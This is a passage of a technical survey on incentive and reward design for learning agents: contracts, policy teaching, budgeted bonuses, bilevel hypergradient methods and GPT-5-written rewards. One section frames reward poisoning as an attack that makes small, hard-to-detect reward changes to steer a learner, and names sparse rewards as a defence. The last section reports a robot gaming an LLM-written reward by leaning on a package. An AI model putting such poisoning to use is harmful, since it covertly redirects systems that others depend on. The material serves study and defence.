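This hardness result bears on the claim by Wu and colleagues that dynamic programming finds the best memoryless contracts to commit to in polynomial time. Dynamic programming misses the best commitment in the three-state game, so their planning method finds subgame-perfect contracts instead. The regret bound for the fast version of their method makes sense only relative to those contracts. Compared with the best commitment in that game, the designer would lose 0.056 in every episode, however much it learned.

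Restricting promises to a grid leaves small errors, so the learner may gain up to some ε by disobeying. Bollini and colleagues repair this by replacing each payment b with

(1 − √ε) × b + √ε × designer's reward.

The learner now has a small stake in the designer's success, so it will not switch to an action that harms the designer much. Over H steps the designer loses at most (H + 1) × √ε, which is 0.04 for three steps and ε = 0.0001. Nudging pays the learner to stick to one action, which is expensive when other actions lead to nearly the same outcomes. With a stake, the learner's action may change, but the bound on the designer's loss does not depend on how similar the actions' outcomes are. The bound also holds however the learner breaks ties.

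### When the two players disagree about the environment

In all these models, the learner knows the true transition probabilities. *Contracting with an Agent Under Model Mismatch* (Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. Its learner best-responds to its own, possibly wrong, model of the environment, while the designer knows the true one. The only change to the linear program is that the constraints use the learner's probabilities. The designer still minimises the expected payment under the true probabilities.

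Suppose the learner in the one-step problem underrates the costly action and thinks it produces L with probability 0.7. The payment for L must then rise from 1 to 1.33, which reduces the designer's payoff from 0.5 to 0.2.

The designer can exploit other mistakes. Suppose the costly action produces a rare outcome X with probability 0.01, the learner believes the probability is 0.1, and the free action never produces X. The designer can pay 8 for X and nothing for anything else. The learner expects to receive 0.1 × 8 = 0.8, which covers the action's cost of 0.8, but it receives only 0.08 on average, for an average loss of 0.72. Limited liability does not prevent this, and neither does the learner's freedom to refuse, because the learner judges the offer by its own beliefs.

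Yılmaz and colleagues saw a milder version of this in simulations with five states, three actions, three steps and payments of at most 2. The designer promised larger payments to a learner with a mistaken model than to one with the correct model, but paid it less and ended up better off. The mistaken learner therefore received less than it expected.

The designer can also infer the learner's beliefs from its actions. The designer starts with 300 candidate models, draws one according to their current probabilities, offers the best contracts for that model, and updates the probabilities after each episode. State transitions carry no information about the learner's beliefs, because they follow the true model. When the candidates included the learner's model and each episode had three steps, the designer identified the learner's model within 200 episodes. With one step per episode, the designer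 sometimes failed, because the learner rarely or never visited some states or tried some actions.

When the learner's model was not among the candidates, the designer could not identify it, even though the closest candidate was very similar. The designer's losses were smaller when many candidates resembled the learner's model. But two models with nearly the same probabilities could still lead to quite different payoffs, because a small difference in beliefs may change the learner's action. The method has no theoretical guarantee yet.

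### What the designer must know, and how real learners respond

| Work | What the designer knows in advance | What it sees during play | How the learner responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ivanov and colleagues, theorems | The whole game | Outcomes | Exactly, with ties in the designer's favour |
| Ivanov and colleagues, experiments | The learner's estimated Q-values, during training | Outcomes, or actions in the Coin Game | Exactly in the game trees, by its own learning in the Coin Game |
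| Wu and colleagues, many steps | The learner's costs | States, and actions after payment | Exactly, in every episode |
| Bollini and colleagues | The whole game | States | Exactly, with any tie-breaking after the repair |
| Yılmaz and colleagues | True transitions, costs and a list of possible beliefs | States and actions | Exactly, given its own fixed beliefs |

Every theorem here assumes that the learner best-responds. Only the Coin Game experiments tested contracts on learners that had to find their responses by trial and error, and on the smaller grid these learners responded well enough only after payments increased. *Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses* (2025) extends the one-shot model to a learner that may choose any nearly optimal action.

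Wu and colleagues defend the assumption for online platforms, where content creators or drivers know their work better than the platform does. They also assume that each learner appears only once, arguing that a single person has little influence on what a large platform learns. They leave learners that are still improving to future work. The assumption of fixed beliefs is harder to defend over 200 episodes, since a learner that keeps earning less than it expected has good reason to revise its model.

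A learner that returns often may also refuse good offers to get higher payments later. In the one-step problem, the best contract leaves the learner indifferent between effort and the free action, so it loses nothing by taking the free action. If the designer then concludes that it underestimated the learner's effort cost and raises the payment to 1.25, the learner's expected payoff rises from 0.1 to 0.325.

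## Changing rewards under a budget or a list of allowed actions

Contract designers pay for outcomes because they cannot see the agent's actions. A designer that sees every action can directly reward the behaviour it wants, but is limited in how much reward it may add or change.

### Making one policy optimal

Zhang and Parkes (2008), in *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation*, studied a designer that wants the learner to follow one particular policy, a problem they call policy teaching. The designer adds a bonus Δ(s) to each state. It cannot punish, so no bonus is negative. It looks for the bonuses that

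minimise the expected discounted sum of Δ(s) under the target policy,

subject to two conditions. In every state, the target action must beat every other action by at least a small margin, and the expected sum must stay within a spending limit.

A fixed target policy determines how often the learner visits each state, so every value is a weighted sum of rewards. The conditions are therefore linear inequalities, and the problem is a linear program, like the search for the cheapest contract.

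Suppose the designer wants the corridor's learner to stay in L, and gives it a bonus of x on every step that it begins there. Staying forever is worth 10x. A learner that tries to leave also collects x until it succeeds, so leaving is worth 0.8566 + 1.22x. Ignoring the margin, the smallest bonus that makes the learner stay is 0.0976 a step, for an expected total of 0.976. When the designer could reward the action of stepping left, 0.0857 a step was enough, because attempts to leave earned no bonus.

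Bonuses on states also cannot make some policies strictly best. Suppose there are two states, and in each the agent can stay or move to the other. The policy of always staying is optimal only if the two states are equally valuable, and then moving is just as good. With bonuses on actions, the designer can make any policy strictly best.

The linear program takes the learner's own reward as an input. The learner's ordinary behaviour gives some information about that reward, but often not its size. For example, a shopper's usual choice of car does not show whether a discount of five dollars or five thousand would change it. In Zhang and Parkes' method, the designer therefore guesses a reward that fits the behaviour so far and offers the bonuses that would work if the guess were right. If the learner does something else, its response rules out the guess and others close to it, and the designer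 tries again. *Policy Teaching Through Reward Function Learning* (Zhang, Parkes and Chen, 2009) gives conditions under which the number of rounds grows only logarithmically, and extends the method to targets that specify the learner's action in only some states.

The basic method assumes that the learner responds to current bonuses and ignores later ones. A learner that looks ahead could act as if it were harder to persuade, like the contract learner that withholds effort so that its pay will rise. Zhang and Parkes report that a simple rule can still teach such a learner the target policy if the learner is patient enough and the policy can be induced within the budget.

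### Choosing which policy to teach

A designer often cares about results and has no particular policy in mind. In *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation*, also from 2008, Zhang and Parkes give the designer its own reward and look for the policy with the highest value under that reward, among those the designer can induce within its budget. This makes the problem NP-hard. The learner's policy is now also an unknown, and the values depend on it nonlinearly.

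To describe the policy, Zhang and Parkes add a variable X(s, a), which is 1 if the learner takes action a in state s and 0 otherwise. The designer's value V and Q-value Q then have to satisfy

|V(s) − Q(s, a)| ≤ M × (1 − X(s, a)),

where M is a large constant. If X is 1, the right-hand side is zero and V(s) must equal Q(s, a). If X is 0, the inequality allows any difference that could occur. Similar inequalities cover the learner's value and the cost of the bonuses. Everything is linear again, but a solver now has to search over combinations of zeros and ones.

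Zhang and Parkes tested this mixed integer program on a simulated example, in which a child walking home from school would rather stay in the park. The parents' budget was usually enough to get the child home after a stop at the park, but seldom enough to get the child straight home. The program took about 20 seconds with 16 states on a desktop computer of the time, and four to seven minutes with 20 states. The time appeared to grow exponentially with the number of states. Checking every policy would have been far slower, since five actions in 20 states give about 95 trillion policies. When the parents also had to discover the child's preferences, the best way of choosing guesses took fewer than seven rounds on average.

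### A fixed budget of bonuses

Ben-Porat, Mansour and colleagues (2024), in *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs*, looked for cases that a designer can solve approximately in reasonable time. Their designer attaches bonuses to actions and has a budget B:

- maximise the designer's value of the learner's policy π
- subject to: all bonuses are at least 0 and add up to at most B
- and π is a best response to the task reward plus the bonuses.

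Play lasts for H steps without discounting, and the learner breaks ties in the designer's favour. The designer can spend up to B on bonuses and, unlike a contract designer, does not subtract them from its payoff.

In their first example, the learner makes two choices between left and right, and every move is certain. Three of the four possible paths matter:

| Path | Worth to the learner | Worth to the designer | Bonus needed |
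|---|---|---|---|
| s₀, s₁, s₄ | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| s₀, s₁, s₃ | 7 | 3.5 | 1 |
| s₀, s₂, s₅ | 6 | 5 | 2 |

Without a bonus, the learner takes the first path. With a budget of 1, the designer puts the whole bonus on going left in s₁, which makes the second path worth 8 to the learner, the same as the first. This raises the designer's value from 2 to 3.5. The designer's favourite path would need a bonus of 2, which exceeds the budget. With a bonus of 0.99 on the second path, the learner would still take the first, so a designer cannot find the best bonus by following small improvements.

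To prove that the general problem is NP-hard, Ben-Porat and colleagues build a game in which the learner enters one of N separate gadgets with equal probability. In gadget i, the learner can do nothing or take an action that gives it a reward of −cᵢ and gives the designer vᵢ. The learner takes the action if the designer adds a bonus of at least cᵢ, and does nothing otherwise. Choosing which gadgets get bonuses within the budget is then the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable set of items under a weight limit.

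For example, suppose the budget is 1 and there are three gadgets. One needs a bonus of 0.6 and is worth 0.9, and the other two each need a bonus of 0.5 and are worth 0.7. The first is worth the most per unit of bonus, but choosing it leaves 0.4, too little for either of the others. The designer's expected value is then 0.9/3 = 0.3. Choosing the other two instead gives 1.4/3 ≈ 0.47.

The budget creates this difficulty. Without a limit, a designer that subtracted the bonuses from its payoff could consider each gadget separately and pay wherever v exceeds c. The definition of the budget also matters. Ben-Porat and colleagues count every bonus the designer promises, while Zhang and Parkes count expected payments. Buying all three gadgets requires promises of 1.6, but the learner visits only one gadget, so the expected payment is 0.53. A budget of 1 would therefore cover all three if it counted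 expected payments.

### Two cases with good approximations

The knapsack problem is hard to solve exactly but easy to approximate by rounding the costs. Ben-Porat and colleagues use rounding in two kinds of game.

In the first kind, the states form a tree, so the learner can reach each state from only one other state, although chance may affect which branch it takes. The algorithm, STAR, relies on the fact that the smallest bonuses that get the learner to switch actions leave its value in every state unchanged. Suppose the learner's usual action is worth 3 to it, and another action leads to a part of the tree worth 2. The designer must add a bonus of 1 for the switch. Any further bonuses in that part of the tree only compensate the learner for worse actions there, so that part is still worth 2 and the switch still requires a bonus of 1.

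STAR can therefore calculate every price in advance. It works back from the ends of the tree, and for each state and each rounded amount of budget, it finds the best way to divide the money among the branches. The result is worth at least as much to the designer as the best use of B, but it may require a budget of B × (1 + α). For S states, A actions and k branches per action, the number of steps grows like

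A × S × k × (S/α)³.

With 100 states, two actions, two branches and α = 0.1, this comes to 400 billion, so a polynomial-time algorithm can still be slow.

According to the theorem, every best response gives this value, but STAR's bonuses leave the learner indifferent, so this holds only if the learner breaks ties in the designer's favor. Nudging removes the need for this assumption, but the extra bonus must be larger earlier in the game so that a learner that departs from the plan cannot make up the loss with later extra bonuses.

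The problem is also NP-hard in the second kind of game, where moves are deterministic but several paths can lead to the same state. If the game were a tree, the problem would be easy, because the designer would only have to pick an endpoint. When paths can merge, a chain of n two-way choices has 2ⁿ paths but needs only about 2n states.

When every move has a certain outcome, the designer can induce a policy exactly when the policy's task reward is at most B below the learner's best. This is why the bonuses in the path example are 8 − 7 = 1 and 8 − 6 = 2. The second algorithm, DFAR, works backwards and records pairs of totals, one for the learner and one for the designer. It discards a pair if another is better for one player and no worse for the other. If all rewards are multiples of ε, few pairs remain and the answer is exact. Otherwise, DFAR rounds the rewards and may need up to Hε of extra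 budget and lose up to Hε in value. This guarantee assumes rewards between 0 and 1. For five steps and ε = 0.01, both limits are 0.05.

Ben-Porat and colleagues tested DFAR on 10,000 random games with five steps and ten actions per state, small enough that they could check every path. The two players' rewards were independent, so a designer with no budget got 2.5 on average, half the maximum. DFAR's average result was always at least as good as its guarantee, and it came closer to the optimum with finer rounding and larger budgets.

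### Keeping the learner to allowed actions

Sometimes a designer can list what the learner must not do but has no target policy. Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, start from the environment's reward R and a list of allowed actions for each state. The designer replaces R with a new reward R′. Every policy within ε of the best under R′ must use only allowed actions in the states it visits. Among the rewards that achieve this, the designer minimises

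size of the change − λ × original score.

The size of the change is the Euclidean distance between R′ and R. The original score is the learner's expected return under R, multiplied by 1 − γ, and λ sets its weight. If several policies are within ε of the best, the designer's result is calculated using the one that is worst for the designer, so the designer does not depend on favourable ties.

If the size of a change didn't matter, the designer could simply put a huge penalty on every forbidden action. When size matters, the designer looks for a smaller change. Suppose there is one state with three actions. The forbidden action has reward 1, and the two allowed actions have rewards 0.6 and 0.2. With ε = 0.1, the better allowed action's reward must exceed the forbidden action's by at least 0.1. The designer could raise the allowed reward to 1.1 or lower the forbidden reward to 0.5, and either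 change has size 0.5. The smallest change raises the allowed reward to 0.85 and lowers the forbidden reward to 0.75, which has size about 0.35 in the Euclidean norm.

Banihashem and colleagues give a formula for this solution whenever actions do not affect the next state, because the designer can then treat each state separately. In general, a change in one state also affects how attractive the routes to it are, and even approximate solutions are hard to find. For any constant p between 0 and 1, it is NP-hard to tell whether the smallest sufficient change is at most ξ or more than

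ξ × √((number of states × number of actions)^(1 − p)).

With 10,000 state-action pairs and p = 0.5, the two amounts differ by a factor of 10. The result holds even if the designer ignores the original score. The factor here grows with the size of the problem, unlike the constant factor in the hardness result of Bollini and colleagues for memoryless contracts.

The difficulty comes from the number of policies the list allows. Two allowed actions in each of 20 states give about a million. Banihashem and colleagues therefore study a substitute problem, in which the designer picks one allowed policy and makes it the only near-optimal one, up to differences in states it never visits. The best solution to this problem also satisfies the original conditions, and its objective is worse by at most

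(ε/μ) × √(number of states × number of actions),

where μ is the smallest positive share of discounted time that any policy spends in a state. With γ = 0.9, a state that the learner visits only once, after 20 steps, has a share of about 0.012. For ε = 0.1 and 100 pairs of states and actions, the bound is then about 82, so it guarantees little in problems with rarely visited states.

The substitute problem is just as hard to solve exactly, so Banihashem and colleagues use a local search. It starts from the allowed policy with the highest original score. For each state that this policy visits, the search bans the action the policy takes there, finds the best remaining policy, and calculates how much the rewards must change to enforce it. If the objective improves, the search continues from the new policy. It stops when no single ban improves the objective.

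They tested the search on three small grids, with γ = 0.9, λ = 1 and ε = 0.1. One had a cliff whose edge was off limits. In another, a forbidden action led to the most valuable of three goals. In the last, the designer wanted to keep the learner off the grass, which the learner liked. Lower numbers are better:

| Policy the designer enforces | Cliff | Forbidden goal | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy, ignoring the list | 0.27 | −2.04 | −9.54 |
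| Best allowed policy | 1.59 | 14.96 | 9.46 |
| Allowed policy with the smallest sacrifice at any one step | 3.93 | 5.00 | 17.26 |
| Result of the local search | 1.59 | 3.82 | 7.92 |

The first row breaks the rules and is only for comparison. On the cliff grid, the search did not improve on the path it started with, a longer one around the edge. The policy with the smallest single sacrifice was useless there because it moved back and forth between the first two cells.

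The search helped most on the grid with the forbidden goal. The three goals gave rewards of 50, 10 and 5, and the one worth 50 was off limits. Enforcing the route to the goal worth 10 required a large change to the rewards, probably because the learner sometimes slipped towards the goal worth 50 and needed a strong incentive not to enter it. The search sent the learner to the goal worth 5 instead. It also chose a less rewarding goal on the grass grid. A designer that wants the learner to do well on the original reward therefore has to choose λ carefully, because a small λ favours smaller changes even if the learner performs poorly.

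### Rewards in only a few states

A designer may also face a limit on how many states can have a reward. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) describes a designer that already knows an optimal policy and wants to help a learner find one sooner. Potential-based shaping with the optimal values as potentials does this very well, but it assigns a different number to almost every action in every state. People find such a reward hard to read, which matters in educational games and when engineers debug.

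Devidze's method, ExpRD, allows rewards in at most B states besides the goals. Any policy that is optimal under the new reward must also be optimal under the original one. This guarantee is weaker than the one for potential-based shaping, because some of the original optimal policies may stop being optimal.

Within these limits, ExpRD looks for the reward that makes good actions easiest to recognise. For a learner that looks h steps beyond its current action, let δₕ be the advantage of the optimal action over another one, counting only rewards within that horizon. Let δ* be the true long-run advantage under the original reward. The method adds up

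−max(0, δ* − δₕ)

over states, wrong actions and several horizons. The best possible total is zero, when the right action stands out at least as clearly at every horizon as it does in the long run.

In the corridor, δ* is 0.0857 for stepping right in L. If the learner considers only its immediate reward, stepping right has no advantage because neither action gives a reward in L, so this horizon contributes −0.0857. If the learner looks one step further ahead, stepping right leads to an expected reward of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.576 and stepping into the wall leads to none, so this horizon contributes zero. Shaping with the optimal values makes δₕ equal to δ* at every horizon, so the overall score is zero.

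For a given set of states, finding the best rewards is a concave problem, which standard software solves efficiently. ExpRD chooses the states greedily, adding whichever one improves the total most. Devidze proves that, for a slightly modified criterion and under several technical assumptions, this method achieves at least a fraction 1 − e^(−c) of the best possible improvement, where c depends on the problem. The fraction is about 63% for c = 1 but only about 10% for c = 0.1, so the guarantee is weak when c is small.

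Devidze tested the method on Q-learners in a 7 × 7 grid with four rooms, where only the goal originally gave a reward, of 10. A hand-made alternative added rewards in five important states, such as doorways, giving 1 for each optimal action and −1 for any other. Learners behaved worse with it. One likely reason is that a learner can collect the reward repeatedly by going back and forth through a doorway, as with one-sided bonuses for progress. ExpRD used the same five states but chose rewards that removed the problem. It also worked well when it chose the states itself.

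### The same problem as an attack

Reward poisoning, an attack in which an outsider tampers with a learner's rewards, poses the same mathematical problem as policy teaching. In Banihashem and colleagues' formulation, the attacker has a target policy and looks for the smallest change in reward that makes every near-optimal policy agree with the target in every state the target visits. The teacher keeps changes small to save money, and the attacker does so to avoid detection. They also have different aims. A teacher might change a delivery robot's rewards to keep it off a dangerous road, while an attacker might change them to send it to a thief.

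| Problem | What is fixed | What the designer optimises | How hard it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching one policy (Zhang and Parkes) | Target policy and spending limit | Lowest expected payments | Linear program |
| Teaching the most valuable policy (Zhang and Parkes) | Spending limit | Highest value to the designer | NP-hard, solved for up to 20 states |
| Budgeted bonuses (Ben-Porat and colleagues) | Sum of promised bonuses | Highest value to the designer | NP-hard, with good approximations for trees and for certain moves |
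| Allowed actions (Banihashem and colleagues) | List of actions and margin ε | Smallest change, less λ times the original score | NP-hard even to approximate |
| Sparse rewards (Devidze) | Number of rewarded states | Clearest advantage for good actions | Easy for given states, greedy search over states |
| Poisoning (Banihashem and colleagues) | Attacker's target policy and margin ε | Smallest change | Efficient approximation |

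The attacker's problem is easier than the problem of a designer with a list of allowed actions, because the attacker has a single target policy and so does not need to search over policies. The local search by Banihashem and colleagues runs an approximate solver for the attack on each policy it checks. The hardness result therefore does not protect a learner from poisoning.

Devidze suggests sparse rewards as a partial defence because people can check them more easily for tampering. A full reward for the four-room grid has 196 numbers, one for each action in each of 49 states. If only five states and the goal had rewards, an engineer would have 24 numbers to check, and a reward anywhere else would be a sign of tampering.

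## Searching for rewards when the learner's response must be estimated

Most methods for budgeted bonuses assume a designer that can compute the learner's response to any reward. In larger problems the designer has to estimate that response, and finding an exactly optimal reward is often NP-hard even with full knowledge. The usual approach is to start from some reward and improve it step by step. If x stands for the adjustable numbers in the reward, the designer's problem is bilevel:

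maximise U(x, πₓ) over x, where πₓ maximises the learner's value under the reward rₓ.

The slope of U in x, counting the change in the learner's policy, is called the hypergradient.

### A learner that responds smoothly

Because an exact best response changes only when a bonus reaches some threshold, many methods assume entropy regularisation, which means that the learner maximises the expected sum of

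γᵗ × [rₓ(s, a) + β × H(s)],

where H(s) is the entropy of its choice in state s, a measure of how random the choice is. The number β is called the temperature. The best policy is then a softmax of the Q-values:

π(a | s) = exp[(Q(s, a) − V(s))/β], with V(s) = β log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/β).

Q and V now include the entropy bonus. Equally good actions get equal probabilities, so there are no ties to break, and the best policy is unique and changes smoothly with x.

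Taking logarithms and differentiating gives

change in log π(a | s) = [G(s, a) − average of G in s]/β,

where G is the slope of Q in x. A change in x affects Q through the rewards and through the learner's later choices. But those choices are already optimal, so a small change in them has no first-order effect on their value. G(s, a) is therefore the expected discounted sum of the slopes of rₓ after action a in state s. If x is a bonus for one action, G is the expected discounted number of times the learner will collect it.

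Let B(s, a) be the designer's advantage from action a, compared with its average over the learner's choices in s. The hypergradient is then

direct effect of x + (1/β) × expected sum of γᵗ × B(s, a) × G(s, a).

Kusaka, Kudo and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower*, call the second part the influence term.

Take the one-step contract problem with visible actions. The costly action costs the learner 0.8 and is worth 1.4 to the designer, and the free action is worth 0.156. If the designer pays x for the costly action and the learner chooses it with probability p, the hypergradient is

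−p + p(1 − p) × (1.244 − x)/β.

At x = 0.8 and β = 0.1, p is 0.5 and the slope is −0.5 + 1.11 = 0.61, so the designer should pay more. The temperature has a large effect on the result:

| β | Best payment | Chance of the costly action | Designer's payoff | Slope at a payment of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.837 | 0.975 | 0.553 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 0.892 | 0.716 | 0.408 | 0.80 |

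A higher temperature makes the slope useful far from the threshold, but it biases the answer. If the learner best-responds exactly, a designer that assumed β = 0.1 offers 0.092 more reward than necessary. The bias can be larger in long games. The entropy bonus is at most β log n per step with n actions, so the softmax policy can lose up to β log n/(1 − γ) in ordinary reward. With two actions, β = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, this limit is 0.69, which is most of the corridor's value.

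### Differentiating through the learner's optimum

The general way to obtain a hypergradient does not need the softmax formula. Let θ be the parameters of the learner's policy and J(x, θ) its objective. At the optimum, the slope of J in θ is zero. When x changes, θ must move so that this slope stays zero, which gives

dθ/dx = −(second derivative of J in θ)⁻¹ × (cross derivative of J in θ and x).

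In the one-step problem, with θ as the log-odds of the costly action, the two derivatives are −βp(1 − p) and p(1 − p), so dθ/dx = 1/β, which agrees with the softmax formula. For a neural network with a million parameters, the matrix would have a trillion entries. It also has no inverse if the learner can change θ in some direction without affecting J. PARL, a 2024 algorithm that uses this method, therefore assumes that the learner's problem has a unique solution.

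*Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal, 2026) uses the softmax formula to avoid the matrix. Its algorithm, AHO, estimates G as it would estimate a Q-value, with the slope of the reward in place of the reward. If a neural network cannot represent the exact softmax policy, the hypergradient has an error proportional to the mismatch. The main application is learning a reward from human preferences. The designer wants a reward that predicts which of two trajectories people prefer, and the learner's policy matters because it generates the trajectories.

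### Penalising the learner's shortfall

Penalty methods do not differentiate the learner's response at all. They treat the learner's policy as something the designer may choose, and charge the designer for choosing one that the learner would not. The charge is λ times the gap

g(x, θ) = best value the learner could get − value it gets with θ,

which is zero only at a best response. The designer maximises U − λg over both x and θ, using first derivatives only.

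In the one-step problem, the penalised learner behaves as if it cared about the designer's payoff with weight 1/λ. At x = 0.8 and β = 0.1, it takes the costly action with probability 0.609 when λ is 10 and 0.511 when λ is 100, while the true probability is 0.5. The resulting slope is 0.48 when λ is 10 and 0.60 when λ is 100, while the exact slope is 0.61.

A large λ therefore reduces the bias, but it also multiplies the noise, because the slope contains λ times the difference between two quantities that the designer must estimate from samples. With B samples per update, the squared error is roughly 1/λ² + λ²/B. Reducing this error to e requires λ² of about 1/e and B of about 1/e². With about 1/e updates, the total is about 1/e³ samples. AHO has no such trade-off, so it needs only about 1/e samples per update, or about 1/e² in total. For e = 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is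 10,000 samples instead of a million.

Zheng, King and Lu (2026), in *Bilevel Optimization over Saddle Points of Zero-Sum Markov Games*, extend the penalty method to a designer that sets rewards for two learners with opposed interests. With entropy regularisation, their game has a unique equilibrium for each x. The gap is now the total that the two players could gain if each best-responded to the other's current policy. Each round of their algorithm, PANDA, has three steps:

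1. Improve an approximate best response for each player by policy gradients.
2. Adjust the pair of policies to improve the designer's objective divided by λ, minus the estimated gap. Steps 1 and 2 alternate several times.
3. Update the reward parameters x.

The convergence proof covers policies stored as tables. It requires bounded, smooth rewards, a minimum probability for every action and every starting state, and the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition. Under the PL condition, the squared slope of the penalised objective is at least a fixed multiple of the gap between its current value and its best value, so the search over policies cannot stall on a plateau or at a poor local optimum.

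In the following table, e is the target for the squared length of the hypergradient:

| Method | Learners | Updates | Samples | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARL | One | 1/e | Not analysed | Unique best response, second derivatives available |
| 2025 penalty method by Gaur and co-workers | One | 1/e | 1/e³ | PL condition |
| Saxena and colleagues | One | 1/e | 1/e² | Policies close to the exact softmax |
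| Zheng and colleagues | Two, opposed | 1/e | 1/e³ | PL condition, tabular policies |

Zheng and colleagues tested PANDA on random games with five states and three actions per player. With λ = 1, the designer's reward looked high, but the policies were so far from equilibrium that real players would not have stuck to them. With λ = 4 or 10, the gap to equilibrium was close to zero, though the designer's reward was slightly lower with λ = 10. In a second test, a sentinel tried to catch an intruder on a 5 × 5 grid, and the designer added rewards to keep the sentinel out of six restricted cells. PANDA led to fewer visits to those cells than three earlier methods, and it also did best on a 20 × 20 grid. Each result is an average of three runs.

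### Several learners, and the value of a stationary point

All these rates measure how quickly a method reaches a stationary point, where the hypergradient is zero. Such a point can be much worse than the best reward. *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (Wei, Han and Fu, 2026) gives an example with two independent learners. The designer can get the first learner to change goal by paying 1, and the second by paying 2. The designer gains 5 if one of them changes goal and 6 if both do.

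| Payments | Designer's gain | Net payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 5 | 4 |
| 0 and 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 6 | 3 |

All four are stationary points. Starting from no payments, a small payment to either learner adds a cost and brings no benefit, so a gradient-based method stays there.

Wei and colleagues solve such problems with another first-order method, which turns the learners' total gap into a constraint. After K updates with step size ξ, their measure of distance from stationarity is at most of order √ξ + √(1/(ξK)). With the best choice of ξ, this bound falls like K^(−1/4), so reaching 0.1 takes about 10,000 updates, ignoring constants. The method allows a learner to have several best responses, but the theorem assumes that the constraint has a well-defined slope at every update. This assumption fails at ties between policies, where the cheapest effective payments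 lie.

They also ran the method on a 6 × 6 grid, where the designer paid two robots to go to less attractive goals. Three runs began with the same payments but different policies, and ended with designer payoffs of 0.07, 1.75 and 8.94. All three converged, with the robots almost exactly best-responding. The run with the highest payoff had started from the policies the designer liked most.

### When the designer sees only behaviour

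A designer that knows nothing about the learner can still change the reward, wait for the learner to adapt, and compare the results. In the one-step problem with β = 0.1, payments of 0.75 and 0.85 earn the designer 0.342 and 0.401, which implies a slope of 0.59, close to the exact 0.61. When the reward has many parameters, the designer can randomly perturb all of them at once. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (2026) proves that with such estimates the average squared hypergradient falls like 1/√K over K updates, so reducing it to e takes about 1/e² updates.

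Kusaka and colleagues use the learner's trajectories more fully. Their designer changes the transition probabilities rather than the rewards, either directly or through its own actions in the game, and it does not know the learner's reward. In each round of their method, RE-HG, the learner adapts to the current environment and the designer records its behaviour. The designer then uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward that would explain this behaviour. It combines this reward with earlier estimates, simulates a learner with the combined reward, and uses the simulation to compute a hypergradient.

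The main obstacle is that potential-based shaping leaves no trace in behaviour, so the inferred reward may include an arbitrary shaping term. This matters because a change in transition probabilities affects the learner through the values of the states it might enter. Suppose the designer could make steps from L to M in the corridor more reliable. Ignoring entropy, the immediate effect on the learner's Q-value, per unit of probability, is

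0.9 × [V(M) − V(L)] = 0.9 × (0.9756 − 0.8566) = 0.107.

If the inferred reward happens to include shaping with potentials of −2, −1 and 0, the values become 1.9756 and 2.8566. The same calculation then gives −0.79, so the designer would conclude that a more reliable step makes heading right less attractive.

A designer that only adds rewards avoids this problem. In its hypergradient, G depends on how often the learner will collect each bonus, which the designer can compute from the learner's policy and the transition probabilities without knowing the learner's own reward. But the designer still has to know β to predict how strongly the learner will respond.

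RE-HG removes the ambiguity by observing the learner in several environments. A shaping term that explains behaviour under one set of transition probabilities generally fails under another, and each of the designer's updates changes those probabilities. Kusaka and colleagues prove that if the learner's reward is a weighted sum of known features and the environments differ enough, the combined estimate is correct up to a constant, which does not affect the hypergradient. With limited data, the method also discards directions in which the behaviour carries almost no information about the weights.

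The simplest test has three states. The designer gains when the learner moves from S₀ to S₁, and the learner wants to continue to S₂. The designer can instead force the learner back to S₀, which penalizes the learner. A designer that ignored the influence term learned to force the learner back every time, after which the learner avoided S₁ and the designer gained nothing. RE-HG learned to let the learner continue to S₂, as did a comparison method that knew the true reward.

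In a harder test, the designer set the insulation and airflow of a building with eight zones, and the learner ran the heating and cooling. RE-HG reached an average return of −130. Even after tuning, the method with the true reward reached only −154, about the same as ignoring the influence term. It had the exact hypergradient, but one zone's temperature mattered so much to the learner that the influence term dominated the updates. RE-HG's estimated reward was less extreme, which kept the updates balanced. When the experimenters made that zone less important, the method with the true reward improved greatly. RE-HG's advantage therefore came from easier optimisation, not from a more accurate hypergradient. RE-HG still needs a simulator or a model of the environment.

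### Language models that write the reward

When the reward is a computer program, the designer can search over whole programs instead of adjusting numbers. In the Reward Design Agent of Lee and colleagues, the designer is GPT-5, which splits an instruction into subtasks and writes several candidate rewards. Each candidate trains a separate policy. GPT-5 then uses videos of the results to score every subtask from 0 to 1 and describe what went wrong. The candidate with the highest average score becomes the basis for the next round. A search has five rounds with four or eight candidates each, so it needs 20 or 40 training runs.

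The main baseline was Eureka, an earlier system that revises rewards from numerical training statistics without observing the behaviour. Lee and colleagues gave it the same language model and amount of compute. They measured success with each benchmark's own test. To measure alignment, they asked GPT-4.1 how well videos matched the instruction.

| Reward | 12 tabletop tasks: alignment | 12 tabletop tasks: success | 4 humanoid tasks: alignment | 4 humanoid tasks: success |
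|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Design Agent | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | Slightly above 0.42 |
| Hand-written dense reward | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

In one humanoid task, the robot had to push a package to a target with both hands. Eureka's reward led it to throw the package. An early reward from the Reward Design Agent led it to lean on the package with its torso. This behavior succeeded every time but had an alignment score of only 0.30. GPT-5 identified the weak hand contact and multiplied the reward for forward motion by the contact value of the less engaged hand. Further revisions raised the alignment score to 0.68.

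On this task and the hardest tabletop one, adding video analysis to a version of Eureka raised alignment from 0.35 to 0.82. Increasing the number of candidates per round from one to eight raised success from 0.20 to 1.0. The alignment scores probably favour the Reward Design Agent somewhat, because its search selects candidates using one OpenAI model's judgement of videos, and another OpenAI model does the final scoring.

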